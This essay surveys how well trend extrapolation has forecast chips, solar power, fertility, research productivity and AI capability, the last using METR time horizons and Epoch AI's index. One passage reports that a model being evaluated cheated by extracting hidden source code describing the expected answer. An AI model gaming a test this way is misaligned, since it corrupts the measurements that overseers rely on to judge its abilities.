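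Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, did level off. It rose from 5 million in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 billion, but at the old pace it would have exceeded 600 billion.

The limit was heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Each new generation of transistors was about 0.7 times as long and as wide as the last, so twice as many fitted in the same area. Capacitance and voltage also fell by a factor of 0.7, and clock speed could rise by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then used half as much power, so the heat from each square millimetre stayed the same. By about 2005 engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage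 fixed, shrinking transistors and raising clock speed by the same factors doubles the heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only with work that a program can divide among them.

Some engineers predicted this. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that, if the trends continued, chips would give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and as the surface of the sun by 2015. Unlike most announcements of the end of Moore's law, his warning included a calculation showing what would go wrong and roughly when.

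### Solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive outlooks with what happened. In the agency's main scenario, the solar capacity installed worldwide each year stayed at about its current level. When installations rose, the agency raised the starting point and drew another nearly flat line.

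In 2015, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that all renewable sources together would add 144 gigawatts (GW) a year until 2040, slightly more than the 130 GW they had added in 2014 (pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*, 2015). In 2025, solar alone added more than 600 GW (PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*). Solar also contributed more to the growth of the world's energy supply that year than any other source (IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*).

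The IEA's scenarios show what would follow from particular government policies, and the agency does not present them as forecasts. But commercial analysts, who were trying to forecast the market, also tended to underestimate its growth. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* criticises the consultancy Wood Mackenzie for predicting several flat years in an industry that had never had them.

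Extending the curve would not have worked well either. Growth in solar deployment has slowed a great deal, although Astral Codex Ten claims that it continues at the same rate every year. Annual installations rose from about 1 GW in 2004 to about 40 GW in 2014, doubling every 1.9 years. Another eleven years at that pace would have brought them to about 2,300 GW in 2025, nearly four times the actual figure. A forecast that installations would stay at their 2014 level would have been much further off, too low by a factor of fifteen.

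Solar installations grew by only about 12% in 2025, a rate at which they would double in six years. The IEA expects them to fall slightly between 2026 and 2028 because of slowdowns in China and the United States (pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025)). pv magazine also reports that in the agency's 2025 outlook, additions average 540 GW a year until 2035 in a scenario that includes only existing policies. That is about the 2024 level, mainly because power grids struggle to absorb more solar. These forecasts resemble the IEA's earlier mistaken ones, but its past errors are a weaker reason to dismiss them now that it gives a cause and growth has visibly slowed.

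### Falling birth rates

The total fertility rate is the number of children the average woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her life. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. In the 1970s and 1980s, United Nations demographers expected fertility in every country to rise or fall to about that level. They later lowered the level they expected, and since 2012 they have used a statistical model based on each country's history and the experience of other countries with low fertility.

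Do the Math's *whiff after whiff* (2024) compares UN fertility projections made from 2010 onwards with later data. South Korea's fertility rate fell from 1.22 to 0.91 between 2010 and 2019, and Finland's from 1.86 to 1.36, while successive projections for both countries showed a recovery. India's rate fell steadily from 2.60 to 2.11, while the projections always showed the decline slowing. The blog mostly chose countries with the steepest declines, where projections were likely to look worst. A commenter who has published on the subject points out that fertility fell less than the UN had expected in most of the countries where most future births will occur.

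The UN has done much better with total population. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) finds that most of its projections of world population since 1968 were within 1% or 2% of the latest estimates, and none was off by more than 5%. Errors for different regions partly cancelled out. Total population also changes slowly, because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. But errors in projected fertility add up over longer periods. The UN's projection for world population in 2100 fell from 11.21 billion in 2015 to 10.18 billion in 2024, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*.

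South Korea's government statisticians made both kinds of error, first predicting too early an end to the fall in fertility and then missing the upturn when it came. Their projections for 2010 to 2060 put fertility in 2022 at 1.37 children per woman, or 1.00 in the low case (Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*). The actual figure was 0.78. They repeatedly postponed the year in which they expected the rate to bottom out, then forecast a further fall to 0.65 in 2025, according to CNN's *South Korea to see population plummet to 1970s levels, government says*. Instead, the rate reached its low of 0.72 in 2023 and then rose faster than in the government's optimistic case (BusinessWorld's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*). By 2025 it was around 0.8, though a two-year rise may not last.

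### Tests on many technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. For each year in a record, it fitted every rule to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with the later costs. The two most relevant rules here are a generalised Moore's law, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, which assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed the second rule for aircraft in 1936.

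Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law's were nearly as good. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but made such poor forecasts that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

The two laws performed almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every three years, then cost falls by about 7.2% a year and both laws fit the record. If production later takes six years to double, Moore's law still predicts a fall of 7.2% a year, but Wright's law predicts only 3.7%. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to tell whether costs would keep falling at the same rate, as Moore's law predicts, or fall more slowly, as Wright's law predicts.

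A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too.

Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors puts numbers on the uncertainty. Their record for solar modules has 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and yearly noise of 0.15 in the logarithm of cost. A module cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, so the central forecast for 2024 is 0.82 × exp(-0.10 × 11), or $0.27. For this forecast, 11 years ahead, the formula gives an expected squared error, in units of the yearly noise, of

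(33 - 1)/(33 - 3) × (11 + 11²/33) = 15.6

Multiplying the square root of 15.6, which is 3.95, by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.59 in the logarithm. Allowing for two such errors in either direction gives a range of $0.08 to $0.89. With the same noise but a record of only five yearly changes, the range would be $0.02 to $3.40, which is too wide to be much use in planning a power station.

In late 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about $0.10 a watt, partly because a glut had pushed prices below cost. That is $0.07 in 2013 dollars, just outside the forecast range. If the forecast allows for shocks that persist from one year to the next, the range widens to about $0.06 to $1.30, which includes the actual price. The trend continued, but a forecaster who gave only the central figure would have predicted more than three times the actual price.

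Two of their other results support extrapolation. Forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that older data still helped to estimate the current rate. They also found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve slightly less than the trend implied, though the data were limited.

These tests cover measured costs. Predictions about which new inventions will succeed have a worse record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* calls MIT Technology Review's forecasts poor and suggests watching components whose performance has improved rapidly for decades.

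### What kept these trends going

Several advantages helped chips and solar panels keep improving. Engineers could measure progress in units that hardly changed, such as dollars per watt, so they knew what to improve. Factories made the products in enormous numbers, and every batch was a chance to find a cheaper method. Lower prices then attracted new buyers, whose money paid for new factories and, for chips, a growing number of researchers.

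No single advantage was enough to keep a trend going. Aircraft speed was an even more stable measure of progress, but too few people wanted to pay for faster planes. Drug companies had growing sales, rising research budgets and mass production, yet each new drug cost more to develop. Mass production makes the same pill cheaper but does little to help a company find the next one, whereas a solar manufacturer can make progress by producing nearly the same panel again.

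Birth rates had none of these advantages, and their decline isn't technological progress. The solar and birth-rate forecasts both assumed that the trend would slow, though no cause was strong enough to slow it. The UN expected fertility to return towards replacement level, but there was no known cause that would bring it there. With clock speeds, by contrast, engineers could calculate how much heat the next increase would produce.

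### Which technologies have long records

The large tests also use biased samples. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find that covered at least ten consecutive years of both costs and production. Companies rarely keep selling a product that stops improving while its rivals get cheaper, and nobody records its price once it is off the market.

Suppose 100 new technologies improve quickly for five years. Thirty then stop improving and disappear from the market two years later, while the other seventy keep improving for decades. A database that requires ten years of data will contain only the seventy, so anyone who tests it will find that early trends always continue. But someone who predicted in the fifth year that all 100 trends would continue would have been wrong 30% of the time. Farmer and Lafond added to this bias when they dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant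 improvement.

For much of the sample, the data also end just before an event that could have broken the trend. Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept, 39 were chemicals or metals, and many of those records stop abruptly because they come from a book published in 1972. The oil crisis began the following year and sharply raised the cost of making plastics and other chemicals from oil.

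## What the slowdowns have in common and where they differ

A large sample of technologies can show how often trends continue, but not why some stop. One possible reason is that each advance makes the next one harder, which economists who study long-run growth have expressed in an equation. The equation covers only part of what happened in physics, aviation, medicine and early AI, but it shows how much extra research a steady pace can require.

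### A model of research and growth

Let A be the knowledge in a field, measured by a result such as crop yield, and let S be research input. The percentage rate at which A grows is

g = c × S^a × A^(-b)

The constant c stands for how good the researchers' methods are. The exponent a is 1 if twice as many researchers produce twice the growth, and less than 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work, as Dirac and Born did in 1925. The exponent b measures how quickly progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates, and is zero if it doesn't get harder.

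Suppose that a = 1, b = 3 and A initially grows by 2% a year. If A doubles while S stays fixed, A^(-3) falls to 2^(-3), or one eighth, of its earlier value, so growth falls to 0.25% a year. Returning to 2% takes eight times the original number of researchers, and 64 times after a second doubling. If the number of researchers never changed, the first doubling would take 117 years, instead of 35 at a steady 2%, and the second would take 933, though progress would never stop completely.

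A therefore grows at a constant rate only if research input grows b/a times as fast. In this example, keeping growth at 2% requires 6% more research every year.

In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which b is zero. In that model, more researchers should bring faster growth, but the United States hired more and more researchers while its economy grew no faster. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a positive b to explain this. Bloom and colleagues, including Jones, later estimated b for particular fields. They measured research input by the "effective number of researchers", which the OECD explains is research spending divided by scientists' wages, so it includes equipment and materials as well as people.

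If a = 1 and growth is steady, b is the growth rate of research input divided by the growth rate of A. The crop figures in the table come from Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find*, an essay that disputes Bloom and colleagues' conclusion but reports their data. The last column shows how much research input must rise to keep A's growth rate constant each time A doubles.

| Measure | Growth per year | Rise in research input | b | Input needed per doubling |
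|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971 to 2014 | 35% | 18 times | 0.2 | 1.14 times |
| Crop yields, 1969 to 2009 | 1.5% | 6 to 24 times | 3 to 5 | 8 to 40 times |
| Total factor productivity in the US, since the 1930s | under 2% | 23 times | about 3 | about 8 times |

Moore's law, the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, is the mildest case in the table by this measure. Chip density doubled more than 21 times, and each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. Crop yields less than doubled, while research on them rose at least sixfold. A field like chips can keep its pace for decades if budgets grow modestly, whereas a field like crops soon needs more researchers than anyone will pay for.

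In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from cancer with the number of published clinical trials. For each trial, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But the figure had risen over the ten years before 1985, so research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder, which a constant b cannot represent.

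The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 study by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and reached the same conclusion.

### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Bloom and colleagues measured results, such as higher yields, rather than counting ideas, and assumed that a given growth in ideas always produces the same growth in results. Asterisk gives an example of how this could mislead. If plant breeders developed better seeds every year but farmers did not buy them, yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive.

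In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues studied the two steps separately. They measured ideas by patents, which they matched to census records of American private firms from 1977 to 2021.

Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar of research had risen. Asterisk puts the increase at about 50%, though the ratio varies so much that it may not have risen at all. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, roughly tripled per dollar. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research budget by 10% tended to get about 2.6% more patents. By 2016, it tended to get about 4.8% more. Earlier economists had seen patents per researcher fall, and Fort and colleagues found the same decline when they looked only at publicly traded companies.

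Patents also remained useful to the firms that held them. In the first five years of the data, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster tended to increase its sales per worker 1.2 points faster. In the last five years the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth that was common to all firms and not explained by patents declined from the early 1990s onwards.

Fort and colleagues do not settle on a reason. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, a post from the Economic Innovation Group, where one of them works, lists several candidates: ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, fewer people may start companies because the workforce grows more slowly, and large firms may use political connections to hold back competitors. Asterisk adds that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It also reports that the stock market values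 the average new patent less than it used to, and treats this as a failure of markets, though the value would also fall if patents had become less useful.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reached a similar conclusion about American manufacturing. According to the abstract, as reproduced on Marginal Revolution, a dollar of research added much more to a firm's productivity in 2018 than in 1976, but the results became obsolete faster. If a firm gains 8% from new ideas each year and loses 3% as rivals overtake its old ones, it improves by 5%. If the loss doubles to 6%, the firm improves by only 2%, even though its researchers are as good as before.

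These findings contradict Bloom and colleagues less than they seem to, because they concern patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure growth rates. If a company with 1,000 patents obtains 100 more in a year, its stock grows by 10%. When it has 2,000 and still obtains 100 a year on the same budget, patents per dollar are unchanged but the growth rate has halved. In the model, new ideas per researcher are proportional to A^(1-b) when a = 1, so they increase as A grows whenever b is less than 1. Rising patents per dollar are therefore hard to reconcile with a b of 3, but they do not show that b is zero. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results for individual firms concern the number of patents, not its growth rate. They add that the country's total stock of patents has grown faster over the period, though research spending also tripled.

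They also concede that patents cover only some of the ideas that matter, and that unpatented ideas could be more important and harder to find. Bloom and Charles Jones commented on the paper before publication, but neither appears to have published a reply.

The challenge is strongest where progress means economic growth, which depends on how markets adopt inventions, and weaker for a single technology, such as chips, where engineers can measure the result directly. Ando and colleagues accept this. They write that researchers do become less productive in narrow areas that are "fished out", and that the number of transistors on a chip grows more slowly as designs meet physical limits (quoted in a Japanese blog post, *研究開発の収益の上昇*, himaginary 2025). Both sides could be right if researchers exhaust one field after another but keep finding new ones.

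### Six causes of slower progress

The exponent b combines several causes of slower progress, and others don't appear in the equation at all.

The simplest explanation is that researchers run out of easy problems. This becomes circular if the only evidence that the remaining problems are hard is that nobody has solved them. It needs independent evidence, such as the fact that soil microbiologists kept finding the same antibiotics.

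A physical limit is different because more money cannot overcome it. A logistic curve can represent such a limit, but the equation cannot, because it has no ceiling.

New data can also become too expensive to collect, so researchers may have plenty of ideas but be unable to afford to find out which are right.

Research input can stop growing for reasons unrelated to the field, such as a government's budget. If b is above zero, progress then slows even though the input has not fallen.

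Progress can stop even when engineers know how to take the next step, because nobody will pay for it or the law forbids it.

The remaining cause is the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a researcher must learn before reaching the frontier of a field. The economist Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the study of laureates' ages, developed this idea. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) argues that researchers can respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower part of the field. Longer training leaves fewer years for research, and narrower experts have to work in teams to cover the same ground.

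Jones's data on inventors fit this. Organizations and Markets' *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge* (2009) quotes his finding that over time inventors made their first invention later, specialised more and worked in larger teams. Inventors in fields with more to learn also specialised more and worked more in teams, but to his surprise they were hardly older at their first invention. His model allows for this, since people entering a deeper field can learn a smaller part of it instead of studying longer.

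During the twentieth century, the average age at a first patent rose by 6.57 years and the average age at a great achievement rose by 4.86 years, according to History News Network's *Science discoveries getting rarer, made by older researchers*. Jones (2010) found in *Age and Great Invention* that innovators did not make up for the later start by achieving more after early middle age.

But longer training cannot explain much of the fall in research productivity. Losing 6.57 years shortens a 40-year career by 16%, while research productivity in the American economy fell by a factor of 41. Narrower expertise may matter more, but its effect is harder to measure. Fort and colleagues point out that Jones's evidence does not connect inventors' ages and team sizes to economic growth.

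### The six causes in four fields

The table gives a judgment of how much each cause contributed to the slowdown in each field.

| Cause | Physics | Aircraft speed | Medicines | Early AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems used up | main | partial | main | partial |
| Physical or mathematical limit | none yet | partial | none | main |
| New data too costly | main | none | main | partial |
| Research input stopped growing | partial | partial | none | partial |
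| Burden of knowledge | partial | none | unclear | none |
| Demand or regulation | partial | main | partial | partial |

In physics, few easy problems remained once theories explained nearly every measurement, and new data became too costly as accelerators grew. The laws of nature put some energies beyond the reach of any accelerator, but CERN could still build a larger one than it has. The number of American physicists also stopped growing, but this happened just as work on the Standard Model sped up, so it can explain the slowdown only in part.

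Physicists now do their prize-winning work later in life, as the burden of knowledge would predict. Their teams have also grown, largely because the machines require so many people. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors. Governments are the only customers for large accelerators, so Congress's cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider counts as a failure of demand.

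The slowdown in aircraft speed came mainly from a lack of customers, and regulation made it worse. Research on speed stopped growing, mainly because demand was weak. Aircraft builders had used up the easy gains from each type of engine, but they knew of other types that could go faster. Heat limited the turbojet, though not the rocket-powered X-15. Lack of data was not a serious obstacle, because test pilots and uncrewed aircraft had already explored much higher speeds. The burden of knowledge does not explain the slowdown either, since engineers with the same training kept making airliners safer and more economical.

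Drug companies had already solved the easier problems, and their old drugs still competed with new ones. No known physical limit applies, because chemists have made only a tiny fraction of the molecules that could be drugs. The expensive data come from trials in patients. A fall in research input cannot explain the slowdown, because input kept rising. Biologists have more to learn than in 1950, but Scannell and his colleagues did not include the burden of knowledge among their four causes, and nobody has separated its effect from the effects of those four. Stricter regulation and the low sales of new antibiotics also contributed.

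Early AI researchers solved the easy problems in their tiny worlds, but they had not run out of simple ideas, since they left neural networks largely unexplored. The main obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, a mathematical problem. Few texts or pictures existed in a form computers could read, which would have held back programs that learned from examples, but most researchers were not trying to build such programs. Funding cuts slowed the field, but they came too late to be the main cause. The burden of knowledge was negligible in a field so young that a doctoral student wrote its most impressive program. Lack of demand mattered mostly in translation.

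### What forecasters could have known

Forecasters had much better information in some of these fields than in others. For aircraft they had an official speed record, though extrapolating it gave speeds that were far too high. For medicines they could have calculated approvals per dollar from published figures. That ratio declined steadily, so extending the trend from 1980 would have predicted the next thirty years fairly accurately. Physicists could plot the energy of their accelerators but not the importance of their discoveries, and early AI researchers had no common measure of progress.

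Researchers and engineers could have calculated some of the limits in advance. An engineer could work out a turbojet's top speed from the heat its compressor could stand. In 1950 Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, so AI researchers knew that no computer could examine them all, but they did not know how far rules of thumb would reduce the search. Drug companies could not have calculated when they would run short of good proteins to target.

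A correct calculation can still mislead if engineers find another method. In 1954 Fermi calculated, not entirely seriously, that reaching a collision energy of 3,000 GeV would take an accelerator around the Earth, which would cost $170 billion and be ready in 1994. The Tevatron reached 60% of that energy in 1987 by colliding two beams in a ring only 6.3 km around.

The slowdowns also differed in how suddenly they came. In the growth model, a rising stock of knowledge slows progress only gradually, which matches the sixty-year decline in drugs per dollar. An abrupt stop suggests another cause, as when faster jets lost their customers and American machine translation lost its funding. Fundamental physics slowed in two stages, first in the 1930s and again in the mid-1970s.

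A new method can restart progress, which in the model means a higher c. The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas do get harder to find, but that people also get better at finding them and devote more resources to the search. It concludes that these improvements have usually outpaced the difficulty, because growth has accelerated over most of history. That argument is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but we can't use it to predict when a particular field will get its next method. Jets beat the last major propeller record six years after it was set. Genetics partly revived drug research around 2010, after sixty years of decline. Good machine translation arrived about half a century after ALPAC's report, and fundamental physics has gone about as long without a new method of this kind, since the mid-1970s.

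## Whether the curves of AI capability show a slowdown

In the 1950s AI researchers had no common measure of progress, but today's forecasters have at least two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be before models start to fail at it. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By late 2026 neither measure showed a slowdown, but METR's measure had become very imprecise for the best models.

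### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks the answers. To measure a task's difficulty, METR pays skilled people to do it and averages the times of those who succeed. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it lacks valid times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

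log(p / (1 - p)) = α - β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is the rate at which the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the odds are even, so its base-2 logarithm is α/β.

The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon 25 minutes. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon and even at the 50% horizon, so their natural logarithm falls from 1.39 to 0 over 2.45 doublings of task length. That makes β about 0.57, which means each doubling cuts the odds by about 43%. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete 36% of tasks that take a person four and a half hours and 24% of those that take nine.

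The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it does not have an even chance on every two-hour task.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

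A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Epoch AI solves this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a version for single questions:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The scores of models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so all the models can be placed on one scale.

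The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, exponential growth in time horizons should appear as a straight line in the ECI, and a slowdown as a downward bend.

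### The latest values

The table shows how METR's estimates have grown. Most of the figures are from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
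| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher than the original 2 hours 17 minutes because METR changed its task set. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. METR's own estimates of the doubling time have also shortened. In 2025 it reported that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though it later corrected an error that had inflated the recent values. Most estimates since then have been around four months.

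The ECI shows a similar trend. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. By the rule of thumb, 14 points a year is one doubling every 4.3 months. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

The rise has also been steady. The best score went from 137 in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 eleven months later, and to 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose by 14 or 15 points a year before GPT-5 and has risen by about 16 a year since, with no sign of a slowdown. Individual scores are uncertain by two or three points, so the small difference is not evidence of acceleration.

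### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the tasks include many that the model fails. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once, so METR's 95% range for its horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. If progress had stopped for a year, a single measurement this imprecise might not show it. Lee points out that such a measurement can't establish a recent acceleration either. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

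Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that they are unrealistic and that the people who provided the human times were a small and biased sample. METR agrees about the tasks, and says the human times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project. Both problems make it hard to convert a horizon into hours of ordinary work, but they matter less for the trend if the tasks and the human times stay the same.

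On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

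### A statistical check of METR's method

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian dropped that assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method was also better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting.

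Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. They also calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's published horizons. The straight line on METR's chart therefore doesn't depend on the details of the conversion.

The finding matters more for future measurements, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take days or weeks. If models keep improving as before, the growth of time horizons will seem to level off if difficulty rises faster and speed up if it rises more slowly.

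### The logistic curve of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania preprint dated 9 February, makes the most direct argument that AI progress is already slowing. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint was published.

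A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so an inflection on 6 June 2025 implies a ceiling. METR originally estimated time horizons of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, and the fitted curve typically missed the data by about 5 minutes. The ceiling must therefore be about 206 minutes, or three and a half hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by about a third when it used a larger task set, and the same adjustment would raise the ceiling to about four and a half hours.

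METR had added Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. It added an estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and even the bottom of that estimate's range is above the adjusted ceiling. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that new models appeared the same day as the preprint, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". This criticism holds for the fitted curve but not for the preprint's general point, since an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would fit all the data so far. Partly for this reason, METR does not fit logistic curves.

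Ge and colleagues were more careful than some of their critics suggest. They said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

They also conceded that their comparison of errors was unfair. The logistic curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the logistic curve to the horizons themselves and scored both curves the same way, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Suppose a curve gives 8 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4, and 135 minutes for one whose horizon is 150. The first estimate is off by a factor of two and the second by only 10%, but the squared errors are 16 and 225, so the second counts fourteen times as much. On logarithms, the first counts more than forty times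 as much. Scoring the horizons themselves therefore favours whichever curve best fits the last few models, which the logistic curve was designed to do.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Their second model is more interesting because it includes a reason for the slowdown. They treated a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve:

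horizon = constant × base × (1 + constant × reasoning)

When two quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates roughly add. If each grows by 5% a month, the product grows by about 10%. The product's growth halves when the first quantity levels off and stops when the second does, unless a third has begun to grow. Ge and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. Aircraft speed followed this pattern, since the record rose only while new types of engine kept appearing.

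They estimated that the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would do so in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's original figure of 2 hours 17 minutes gives a little under seven hours by then. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had passed that level by the spring, so both curves were too low.

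Other evidence conflicts with the idea that base ability levelled off in 2024. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer questions without writing out any reasoning. Recent models had an even chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, and the length of question they could answer at that rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019. That growth is much slower than METR's trend, but it isn't a plateau. The questions came from 43 benchmarks in various subjects, so they are not directly comparable with METR's tasks.

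Their broader point is still sound. If reasoning caused most of the recent growth, continued growth may depend on another invention with as large an effect, and we can't tell from a fitted curve whether one is coming.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures of AI capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the data up to a certain date and checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

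Progress had clearly accelerated on three measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

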